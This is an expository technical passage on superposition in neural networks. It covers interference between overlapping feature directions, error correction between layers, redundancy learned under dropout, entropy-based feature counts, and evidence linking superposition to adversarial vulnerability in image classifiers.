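Random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, because a unit vector's squared inner products with d perpendicular axes add up to 1. If k features are active with strength 1, the interference when reading an inactive feature has a variance of about k/d. Careful spacing cannot reduce the average interference by much once there are several times as many directions as dimensions. Tight frames reach the minimum average squared overlap, which is 0.0017 for 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, compared with 0.0020 for random directions.

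The formula k/d also doesn't depend on M. Most of the accuracy is lost when the directions stop being perpendicular. Beyond a few features per dimension, each additional feature adds little interference to any one reading, but it adds another reading that can go wrong.

### Counting false detections

Suppose a layer has 4,096 features along random directions in 512 dimensions, and five features are active with strength 1. A feature counts as present if its reading is above 0.5, halfway between the ideal values of 0 and 1. The following estimates treat the total error in each reading as Gaussian.

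| Features | Dimensions | Noise per neuron (s) | Spread of an inactive feature's reading | False detections per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096, random | 512 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 4,096, random | 512 | 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.8 |
| 512, perpendicular | 512 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.00015 |
| 4,096, random | 1,024 | 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.09 |

Without noise, the interference has a standard deviation of √(5/512) = 0.099. The threshold is then about five standard deviations from zero, so an inactive feature crosses it about twice in ten million readings. With 4,091 inactive features, this produces about one false detection per thousand inputs.

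The noise is about as large as the interference, and the layer with perpendicular features shows that it is just as harmless alone. When both are present, their variances add, so the interference uses up margin that would otherwise have absorbed the noise. The threshold is then only 3.6 standard deviations away, and the layer has a false detection on most inputs. Compared with the layer with perpendicular features under the same noise, it has eight times as many features that can give a false reading, and each is about 650 times as likely to do so.

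Doubling the number of dimensions halves the variance of the interference and cuts false detections about ninefold. The noise term stays the same because the directions still have unit length, and noise averages out only if each feature's energy grows. If each neuron carried as strong a signal as before, every direction would be √2 times longer, the noise would also shrink relative to the signal, and false detections would fall back to about 0.001.

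Doubling the number of features to 8,192 in the original 512 dimensions only doubles the false detections, to about 1.5, while doubling the number of active features to ten raises them to about 7. Extra features therefore add fairly few false detections if they stay rare, but many more if they make each input activate more features.

The reader can recover some margin by using a higher threshold, which serves the same purpose as the negative bias in the toy model. Raising the threshold to 0.6 cuts false detections from 0.8 to about 0.04 per input, while the reader misses about 0.007 of the five active features. This works well because every active feature has strength 1. If strengths vary, a higher threshold misses the weak features, and the strong ones cause proportionally more interference.

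In a layer of fixed width, adding features increases capacity but reduces the noise margin. Widening the layer or representing fewer features restores the margin. These estimates assume random noise, not perturbations chosen to push a particular reading over the threshold.

### Guarantees for every combination

The estimates also describe typical combinations of features, in which positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. In the worst case, all the overlaps have the same sign and their sizes add. Keeping every overlap below ε/k is enough to keep the interference below ε for any set of k features with strengths up to 1. When M is well above d, the Welch bound implies that the largest overlap is at least about 1/√d, so meeting this condition requires d to be at least about k²/ε².

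Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that this dependence on k is nearly unavoidable for linear readers. About k²·log M dimensions are enough, and at least about (k²/log k)·log(M/k) are necessary. The lower bound holds even if the reading directions differ from the storage directions. Adding a bias and an activation function to each reader doesn't change the required number of dimensions much.

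A nonlinear reader that searches for a sparse code needs only about k·log(M/k) dimensions. With either kind of reader, the number of features can grow exponentially with d. But doubling the number of active features, k, takes roughly four times the dimensions for a guaranteed linear reading and roughly twice for a sparse search.

A guarantee based on overlaps is limited by the closest pair of directions, as are the stability guarantees for sparse codes. For the 4,096 random directions, it covers only two active features, although five typically cause almost no errors when there is no noise. Garg and colleagues require accuracy on every input, which may be stricter than necessary for a language model that makes occasional mistakes.

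### Cleaning up between layers

A network also has to compute new features from the stored ones, and errors in one layer's readings affect the next layer's results. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how a network could compute these features without the errors growing out of control. In their basic task, the network detects every pair of active features among M on-off features.

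The obvious method gives each pair of features its own neuron, which computes ReLU(a1 + a2 − 1). This is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise, but covering every pair takes about M²/2 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so it is active only when at least two features in its subset are on. The reading for a pair is the average over all neurons connected to both features. Other active features disturb some of these neurons, but this is rare when few features are active, and averaging reduces the interference just as it reduces noise in frames.

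The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log M if each input feature has its own neuron, and roughly as √M if the inputs are themselves in superposition. But the theorems describe very large M. Shi and colleagues point out that the logarithmic factor in the first result is about 25 billion for a million features.

The readings are still approximate. If another layer of the same kind takes them as inputs, the errors can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert a correction layer after each computing layer.

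Correction works because an on-off feature has only two valid values, 0 and 1. If a reading r is 0.1 or 0.9, the true value is presumably 0 or 1 respectively, and a function that is flat near both ends restores it. For instance, 2·ReLU(r − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(r − 0.75) turns 0.1 into 0 and 0.9 into 1. Readings in the middle stay ambiguous, so correction works only while the combined interference and noise stay within a margin.

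Correcting each feature separately in this way would take two neurons per feature, which is more than a layer in superposition has. The correction must therefore share neurons between features, and Hänni and colleagues prove that this can work for up to about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) likewise traces the d^1.5 scale to the amount of error the correction can tolerate.

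A network of width d can imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5 by alternating the two kinds of layer. The circuit can have any depth up to a power of its width. The imitation works on all but a negligible fraction of inputs, as long as few features are active at every step. The circuit's width is far below the exponential number of features that a layer of width d could store without computing with them.

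*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a different construction, in which each block of layers produces exact results, so errors don't accumulate. It computes M′ pairwise combinations with about √M′·log M′ neurons when at most two features are active. Allowing k active features multiplies the number of neurons by about k·2^k·log M, so this construction also becomes impractically large when many features are active.

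Adler and Shavit also prove an upper limit on M′ by counting bits. If a network design can compute any ordered list of M′ pairs given the right weights, those weights must specify the list, and this takes about M′·log M′ bits. A fixed number of d × d weight matrices with fixed precision holds on the order of d² bits, so M′ can be at most about d²/log d. The limit applies only to designs that can compute every such list, so a network specialized for one regular task can exceed it, as the construction for all pairs does.

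### Evidence from trained networks

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. An early candidate for a trained example was a network from Braun and colleagues, whose 50 neurons seemed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 outputs perfectly and ignored the rest. But *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced this advantage to a path that bypassed the neurons and mixed the inputs with one another. Removing the mixing eliminated the advantage.

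*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes the same task without mixing and with a different loss. Under squared error, the network still computed half the outputs and neglected the other half. Trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. The fourth power weights a few large errors more heavily than many small ones, so neglecting a feature adds a lot to the loss. According to Shi and colleagues, each feature in this solution uses five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves ten to twelve features. The outputs are about a fifth too small on average.

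For language models, the evidence is less direct because nobody knows their features in advance. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a side effect of error correction. A network that corrects errors should suppress small disturbances, which usually come from interference, and respond once a disturbance along a feature's direction is large enough to look like a real signal. If a disturbance is split between two feature directions, each gets only part of it, so the total disturbance should have to be larger to produce the same response.

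In one experiment, researchers changed the activation vector at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. Small changes had little effect. To get candidate feature directions, they averaged the activation differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For each pair of directions, they then measured how large a change was needed to produce a noticeable effect, both along each direction and along mixtures of the two.

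They summarize the result as an exponent q. If c1 and c2 are the parts of a disturbance along the two directions, each relative to the size that would be sufficient alone, the response reaches its threshold when

|c1|^q + |c2|^q = 1

When q = 2, a mixture needs the same total size as a single direction, so neither direction is special. In this case, a network cannot favor more directions than it has dimensions, d, because its response depends on a quadratic form with at most d nonzero eigenvalues. When q is larger, a mixture needs a larger total size than a single direction.

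The median exponent was 2.30 for directions from matched prompts and 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 2.02 for both random directions and directions built from differences between unrelated texts. The result for matched prompts held in five other language models. The exponent fell toward 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the directions away from the candidates.

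The effect is consistent but small. With an exponent of 2.3, a disturbance along an equal mixture of directions must be only about 5% larger than one along a single direction. Imperfect candidate directions may be hiding part of the effect. In a toy network built to remove noise from known features, the true directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6.

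Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. For example, ordinary activation vectors may lie near a curved surface of lower dimension, and the network may push small deviations back toward that surface without treating individual features separately. A high exponent is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with the highest exponents found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

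## What networks learn when units fail at random

During training with dropout, each neuron in a layer outputs zero with probability D at each step, leaving the next layer to work with the rest. Different neurons drop out each time, so a backup for one particular neuron is not enough. After training, all neurons normally stay on. Dropout was meant to stop networks from depending too heavily on a few neurons, but it is also useful for studying redundancy because experimenters can set the amount of noise and compare networks trained with different amounts.

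### Noise that grows with the signal

Most implementations divide the surviving outputs by 1 − D, which keeps each neuron's average output the same. Suppose N neurons read r quantities through a tight frame of unit vectors, and the next layer applies the standard reconstruction without knowing which neurons failed. The reconstruction is then correct on average, with an expected squared error of

(r/N)·D/(1 − D)·‖x‖²

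At D = 0.2, this is 0.25·‖x‖² for two perpendicular neurons, 0.17·‖x‖² for the three neurons at 120 degrees, and 0.025·‖x‖² at a redundancy ratio of ten.

With dropout, as with independent noise of fixed size, the error is inversely proportional to the redundancy ratio, but it also grows with the signal. Strengthening a neuron's output works as well as adding a neuron when the noise has a fixed size. It does not help against dropout, because doubling a neuron's output also doubles what is lost when the neuron fails. To reduce the error from dropout, the network has to spread each quantity over more neurons.

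The simplest way for a network to keep its features when a neuron fails is to copy them. If two features each have two identical neurons, the network can lose any one of the four without losing a feature, and each neuron still has one meaning. Three neurons that output a1, a2 and a1 + a2 also preserve both features after any single loss, as long as the next layer can detect which neuron is missing. This uses one fewer neuron, but the third responds to both features, so it is polysemantic.

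### How much information survives several layers

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a network with dropout as a series of noisy channels. Let C be the capacity of a layer without dropout, meaning the most information it can carry. A network that uses all of this capacity has no redundancy, so the first dropout layer destroys a fraction D of the information. The second destroys a fraction D of what is left, and so on. After L layers, the remaining capacity is about

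C·(1 − D)^L

With error correction, the network sends less information and uses the rest of its capacity for redundancy. If each layer can restore the full message before the next round of dropout, about C·(1 − D) gets through regardless of the number of layers. At a dropout rate of D = 0.2, the capacity after five layers is 0.33·C without error correction and 0.8·C with it. After twenty layers, the capacity without error correction falls to about 0.01·C, while the capacity with it is still 0.8·C.

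The formal proof covers one dropout layer. For the upper limit, Marshall and Kirchner compare dropout with a channel that marks every value it erases. The marks can only help the receiver, and this channel has a capacity of (1 − D)·C. For the lower limit, they use a code that never contains zero, so a zero always means a dropped neuron. For a neuron with 256 possible outputs, excluding zero only reduces the information it can carry from 8 bits to 7.994 bits.

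The proof does not show that an ordinary layer can restore the message. Codes that come close to the theoretical limit usually work on long blocks of data and take a lot of computation to decode. An inactive ReLU neuron also outputs zero, just as a dropped one does, so the next layer often cannot distinguish the two.

Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to pass information through many dropout layers, then estimated how much information about the input remained at each layer. After training, this amount no longer fell exponentially with depth, which is evidence that some error correction is possible. The task was deliberately simple, requiring the network only to preserve information.

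### Signs of redundancy in trained networks

Marshall and Kirchner also looked for redundancy in an image autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures. They computed the covariance matrix of each layer's activations. The eigenvalues of this matrix give the variance along each principal direction.

If the three neurons at 120 degrees carry two independent quantities with variance 1, the eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and the zero belongs to the spare dimension. If three neurons carried three such quantities separately, the eigenvalues would all be 1. The eigenvalues of a redundant code therefore fall off quickly. In an ideal linear error-correcting code, they stay level and then drop to zero in a single step.

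In real networks the decline is more gradual, and the n-th eigenvalue is roughly proportional to n^α, with α negative. Marshall and Kirchner trained networks with dropout rates of up to 80% and found that higher rates generally gave a steeper decline. At a rate of 20%, α was already close to −1, about the value neuroscientists have measured in the visual cortex of mice and macaques. In the middle and late layers, more dropout also made the curve look more like a step.

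The step was never sharp, though, and Marshall and Kirchner did not identify the code that the networks had learned. They also caution that the power law fits the later layers poorly. A more basic problem is that eigenvalues can fall off quickly either because the network spread the same information over more neurons or because it kept less information.

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, found two effects of dropout in networks small enough that the effects could be measured separately. Each network had two hidden layers of ten neurons and learned a logical function of two inputs. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers, measured as the information that several neurons each provide on their own. In networks that only had to copy the first input, dropout also reduced the information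 they took from the irrelevant second input.

The extra redundancy made these networks more robust. After training with dropout, a copying network could lose more than half its neurons before its performance declined. Networks that computed exclusive-or, which requires combining both inputs, stayed sensitive to losing neurons whose information was useful only together with that of others.

### Counting effective features

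Eigenvalues cannot count features in superposition, because a layer of N neurons has at most N nonzero eigenvalues however many features it stores. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a sparse autoencoder instead. They run it on many activation vectors, add up each latent's activation, and divide by the total for all latents. This gives latent i a share pi, and the shares add up to 1. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

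F = exp(−Σ pi·ln pi)

Dividing the number of effective features, F, by the number of neurons, N, gives their measure of superposition, ψ = F/N. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is only 2.6, because weak or rare latents contribute less. In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active, but the formula gave 5,600 effective features.

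F is better understood as a measure of how evenly a layer's activity is distributed over the latents than as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, which is how Bereska and colleagues interpret it. Four features need four neurons to have perpendicular directions, even if their shares of the activity are unequal and F is 2.6.

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced, each of which represented 20 features in five neurons. The values they obtained through sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed directly from each network's weights. This means that the measure ranks the toy networks almost correctly, but it does not show that the counts are right.

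The counts also depend on how the autoencoder is trained. For a network with 64 hidden neurons, Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary from half to 16 times the layer's width. As the dictionary grew, the count leveled off with an L1 penalty of at least 0.1 but kept rising with a penalty of 0.01, which they attribute to the autoencoder splitting single features into several latents. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. They therefore recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, not as an absolute count.

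In one case the absolute count did seem meaningful. Networks that reversed short sequences had about 12 effective features, and networks that sorted them had about 10. When Bereska and colleagues compressed these networks to fewer dimensions than that, the networks stopped working, and ψ did not rise above 1. This is probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, so the features are not sparse enough for superposition.

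### Dropout and the number of features

Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced ψ in networks trained on a task called multi-task sparse parity. One might expect an increase if dropout makes networks more redundant and redundancy makes neurons polysemantic. In the task, the input contains three groups of four bits and a code that selects one group, and the network must determine whether the number of ones in that group is odd. The networks had one hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 90%.

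The number of effective features fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to 50%. The drop was sharp in narrow networks and smaller in wide ones. (Training on adversarial inputs, by contrast, raised the count in some networks and lowered it in others.)

Bereska and colleagues suggest that the two findings fit together because polysemanticity and superposition differ. For example, a layer might have 100 features and 100 neurons, one for each feature. Every neuron then has one meaning, and ψ is 1. If dropout forces each feature to occupy six neurons, so that the layer has room for only 50 features, each neuron responds to 50·6/100 = 3 features on average, while ψ falls to 0.5. The neurons become harder to interpret even though the layer represents fewer features.

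Dropout would raise the redundancy ratio N/r and lower the overcompleteness ratio M/d. In a layer of fixed width, one ratio can increase only if the other decreases.

This explanation is a hypothesis, and Bereska and colleagues call their experiment exploratory. They support the hypothesis with the difference between narrow and wide networks: a wide layer has more spare neurons, so it can add redundancy without giving up as many features. However, they did not report how many neurons each feature used. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the network may have failed to learn some of the missing features rather than given them up to make room. The small networks of Proca and colleagues are more direct evidence that redundancy can rise while irrelevant information disappears, but they performed a different task and had only ten neurons per layer.

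Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found a weak tendency for more interpretable neurons to be more robust to noise. The opposite might be expected if redundancy makes neurons polysemantic. They scored the interpretability of neurons in an early layer of an image classifier by how similar the five images that most excited each neuron were, then measured how much the neurons' responses changed when Gaussian noise was added to the input images.

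Klindt and colleagues compared the interpretability of directions in activation space with their sensitivity to small changes in the image, and found a rank correlation of −0.18, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ranks. The result doesn't conflict with the hypothesis about dropout, because noise in an image affects a neuron's input, while dropout removes its output. A neuron can respond reliably to one clear pattern and still be the only neuron that does, in which case its failure would harm the network's performance.

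### Redundancy without dropout

Networks can also become redundant without any neurons failing during training. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers. They kept a random group of neurons, set the rest to zero, and measured the error without retraining.

Above a certain group size, these reduced networks performed about as well as complete networks trained at that width, and could classify almost all the training images correctly. The minimum size was about 50 of 512 neurons for telling odd from even handwritten digits, 100 of 512 for the ten-class image set CIFAR-10, and 200 of 1,024 for the hundred-class CIFAR-100. Doimo and colleagues call groups above the minimum size clones. Each clone as a whole carries nearly the same information as the others, so individual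 neurons need not have exact duplicates.

Two further measurements support this description. A linear map could reconstruct the entire layer's activations almost perfectly from a single clone, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons, as averaging requires. The networks' excess test error (the error above that of a large ensemble) fell roughly as one over the square root of the width. Doimo and colleagues take this as a sign that the network averages over its clones, as one would average repeated measurements. The exponent alone is weaker evidence, since Geiger and colleagues found that error fell as one over the width in networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

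Clones appeared only under certain conditions:

- Training had to include weight decay.
- It had to continue until the network made no errors on the training data.
- The whole network had to be wide enough. Widening only the last layer of a network that was too narrow did not help.

Doimo and colleagues found no clones on ImageNet, a much larger image collection with 1,000 classes, even with 8,192 neurons in the last layer. The network still misclassified about 8% of its training images.

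The redundancy ratio can explain the difference. For CIFAR-10, the activations in the last layer varied along only about 12 dimensions, which left most of the 512 neurons spare. A network with more to represent may have no neurons left over for clones, even in a much wider layer. Large language models don't usually fit their training data perfectly either, so there is little reason to expect clones in them.

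### Recovering the input from noisy activations

Redundancy can also be measured by adding noise to a layer and checking whether the input can still be recovered. *Readout Representation*, whose toy model illustrates how extra neurons absorb perturbations, describes this experiment on trained vision and language models, using 64 images and 64 texts. The experimenters added Gaussian noise to a layer's activations, then searched for an input whose activations matched the noisy ones as closely as possible.

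In the lower layers of the image classifier VGG19, images could be recovered almost perfectly from activations that had a correlation of only 0.3 with the originals, which means the noise had about ten times the variance of the signal. Results were similar for the lower layers of the language models BERT and OPT-350m. For GPT-2, recovery was much less accurate, though still well above chance.

This works partly because the layers are so large. A layer of VGG19 used in the experiment has about 800,000 outputs, while the image has about 150,000 pixel values, many of which are predictable from their neighbors. Most random noise therefore points away from any activation vector that an image could produce, and the search discards it. Layers with more outputs generally tolerated more noise, although this trend weakened in the later layers. The search could not recover images made of random pixels,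 which lack this predictability, from noisy activations within the required accuracy.

The experiment shows that the information survives, but not that the network can use it. The search repeatedly adjusts a candidate input and runs it through the network, while the next layer has only a single pass and fixed weights. In VGG19, correctly classified images tolerated more noise than misclassified ones, particularly in the later layers. This is some evidence that the measure is relevant to performance, but the comparison used only eight images of each kind.

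The weak result for GPT-2 is consistent with a measurement by Marshall and Kirchner. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of the model, the eigenvalues fell off more slowly than 1/n at every depth, which suggests a code with relatively little redundancy.

### Noise inside language models

Recent language models tolerate small perturbations of their activations, even though developers often train them without dropout. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiments on Gemma-2-9B, changing activations toward a random direction typically had less effect than an equally large change toward a direction for wealth or gender.

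Error correction would explain this difference, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider a more general kind of learned robustness, in which many nearby activation vectors lead to the same later result.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracks a perturbation through the layers of a language model. The experimenters added a vector to the model's residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, and compared the result with an undisturbed run. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the two runs returned toward 1. The difference between the runs also shrank in absolute terms along the direction of the added vector, roughly exponentially, so later layers must have been canceling part of the disturbance. Dilution could explain the rise in similarity, since later layers keep adding to the stream and make the disturbance relatively smaller, but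 it could not cause the absolute shrinkage.

Models can detect noise despite the cancellation, according to *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026). The experimenters applied the noise in every layer while the model read a particular sentence, and tested the model with two-choice questions. A model can answer correctly only if some trace of the noise reaches the layers that produce the answer.

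## Why worst-case perturbations differ from random noise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested an image classifier that was right on 89% of ordinary images and 77% of images degraded by blur, noise or simulated weather. Its accuracy fell to 14% when they chose the changes to mislead it, although no color value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. Estimates that assume random errors do not cover changes chosen in this way.

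### How small overlaps add up

A disturbance chosen to change a single reading affects it more than a random disturbance of the same length typically does. In 512 dimensions, the inner product of a random disturbance of length ε with a feature's direction is typically about ε/√512, or 0.044ε. For a disturbance along the feature's direction, the inner product is ε, about 23 times as large. This is true even if all feature directions are perpendicular, so adversarial examples do not require superposition.

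Superposition adds another way to change a reading, which is to change other features. Suppose each strength aj changes by a small amount δj, while feature i itself stays the same. The reading of feature i then changes by

Σj≠i δj·⟨vi, vj⟩

With perpendicular directions this is zero. With overlapping directions and random δj, the terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel. But if δj = c·⟨vi, vj⟩ for some positive constant c, no term is negative, and the sum is

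c·Σj≠i ⟨vi, vj⟩²

Suppose the strength of every feature other than i changes by c times its overlap with feature i. For 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the squared overlaps average 1/512, so these changes raise feature i's reading by about 8c. With c = 1/16, the reading rises by 0.5, enough for an absent feature to reach a detection threshold halfway between 0 and 1. Each of the other strengths changes by only about 0.003, and together the changes form a vector of length 0.18. Getting the same rise by changing feature i's own strength would take a change of 0.5. Random changes with a length of 0.18 would typically move the reading by about 0.008.

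The number of features also matters more in the worst case. Chosen changes can use all M features, and the largest effect of a change of a given length grows as √(M/d). Doubling the number of features in a layer of fixed dimension d increases this effect by about 40%, while the typical interference in each reading stays the same.

Sparsity doesn't help against worst-case perturbations, because thousands of features are slightly active at once. A negative bias helps only up to a point, because many small contributions with the same sign can add up to more than the bias cancels, as Gorton and Lewis explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

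The calculation still overstates what an attacker can do, because an attacker can change only the network's input. Earlier layers limit which combinations of strengths are possible, and a network that corrects errors between layers might erase changes as small as 0.003. But Gorton and Lewis point out that an attacker can exploit overlaps in every layer, so that errors from one layer add to those in the next.

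### Interventions in toy models

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition might contribute to adversarial examples. They attacked their toy networks with perturbations 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They noted that the idea could also explain why robust networks tend to be less accurate and easier to interpret, since such networks would have to represent fewer features. However, they hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice, because other theories explain adversarial examples without it.

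Gorton and Lewis tested the idea with two interventions on toy networks that had 100 features and 20 dimensions. First, they varied superposition by training 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. Networks trained on rarer features had more superposition and were more vulnerable. With the attacks that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

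With a more standard gradient-based attack, vulnerability also rose overall but dropped sharply where the features formed opposite pairs. This drop means that vulnerability cannot depend only on the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the drop, but it may occur because when one feature in a pair becomes slightly active, the reading of the other goes negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

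Gorton and Lewis's second intervention was adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and represented fewer features per dimension. In one pair they compared in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had also briefly tried adversarial training, and found that eliminating superposition required attacks 80% as large as the average input.

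The first intervention is evidence that superposition causes vulnerability in the toy model, although changing how often features are active also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis expect this to hide part of the effect, not create it. The second intervention is evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition, but that reduction may not be what makes the networks robust. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so something else must have changed too. Gorton and Lewis suspect it was the arrangement of the directions.

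Stevinson and colleagues studied the arrangement more closely in a toy classifier. Its input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must compress the input into a few dimensions before choosing a class. Since the correct answer is always known, they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

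They derived the most effective small change for turning class s into class t. If vi is the direction along which the network stores input i, and ws and wt are the directions along which it reads the two classes, input i should change in proportion to

⟨vi, wt − ws⟩

Attacks found by a gradient-based search had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, but this is weak evidence that superposition is the cause, because the formula gives the gradient of the difference between two outputs. An effective attack on a linear network has to follow that gradient whether or not the directions overlap.

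Removing the overlap is a better test. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded. The table shows the network's accuracy under attack as the number of classes per dimension increased.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
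|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes also increases from left to right, which by itself makes the task harder. But this can't explain the whole decline, since accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues made one class's direction perpendicular to all the others. Attacks that turned one of the remaining classes into another then left the inputs for the perpendicular class unchanged.

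The arrangement also affects whether an attack on one network works on another. When evidence for different classes was independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were linked in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When neighboring classes in a cycle tended to be active together, all the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

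### Evidence from image classifiers

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct because nobody can set the amount of superposition throughout the network. Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. They trained sparse autoencoders on the classifiers' activations, allowing each autoencoder 8, 16 or 32 active latents. Reconstruction error was smaller for more robust classifiers.

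Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But activations that vary mainly along a few dimensions are also easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis standardized the activations to give every neuron the same variance, but the neurons may still be correlated, so the activations could still vary mainly along a few dimensions.

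Adversarial images also activated more latents than ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351. This fits the idea that attacks work by slightly activating many features. The increase could also occur because adversarial images differ from those the autoencoder was trained on, although a weaker attack hardly changed the number of active latents at that stage.

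Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output, which let them control superposition in that layer. For each attack, they compared its effect on each class with the overlap between the direction of the class and the direction of the attack. They left out the original and target classes because any successful attack must affect them.

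On the ten-class image set CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. The same pattern appeared in CIFAR-10 classifiers without a narrow layer. When stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

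Overlap between classes therefore helps predict which other classes an attack will affect. It did not predict how often attacks succeeded:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap between classes | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues argue from these accuracies that vulnerability is not simply a result of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with more dimensions. But the table also shows that removing most of the overlap in the last layer barely made the classifier more robust to attacks. Features in earlier layers may still have overlapped, and weaker attacks might have revealed a larger difference. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial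 vulnerability but not necessary.

### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition is a main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition in every kind of network. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction with their entropy-based count of effective features. They trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer of each network.

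In the small networks, the effect of adversarial training depended on the number of classes. With two classes, it raised the number of effective features to as much as twice the baseline. With ten, it lowered the number by up to 60%, particularly in early layers. With three, moderate attacks during training tended to raise the number and stronger attacks tended to lower it. The clothing pictures, which are harder to classify than digits, shifted the results toward fewer features.

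Width had the opposite effect. Networks with a single hidden layer of eight neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half their effective features, and the deepest layers gained up to four times the baseline. When Bereska and colleagues reduced the network to a quarter of its width, the gain in the deep layers disappeared.

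Bereska and colleagues describe these results as two regimes. In the abundance regime, a network has ample capacity for its task and adds features that help it resist attacks. In the scarcity regime, it has too little capacity and loses features. Some results do not fit this pattern. For example, fully connected networks sometimes had fewer effective features with two classes than with three. They did not test whether the change in features caused the change in robustness.

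A network can represent more features without more superposition. If a layer of 512 neurons goes from 50 effective features to 100, it still has enough neurons to give every feature a perpendicular direction. Bereska and colleagues report changes relative to each network's baseline, so a doubling from a low baseline may not add any overlap. Their results rule out the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features, but overlap may still make networks vulnerable where it occurs.

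### Which features disappear

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes a reason why adversarial training sometimes reduces superposition. It builds on the 2019 argument by Ilyas and colleagues that classifiers rely partly on non-robust features, patterns that help on ordinary inputs but that small perturbations easily change. According to Elimadi, adversarial training makes a network drop these features, so it has fewer to store and less superposition.

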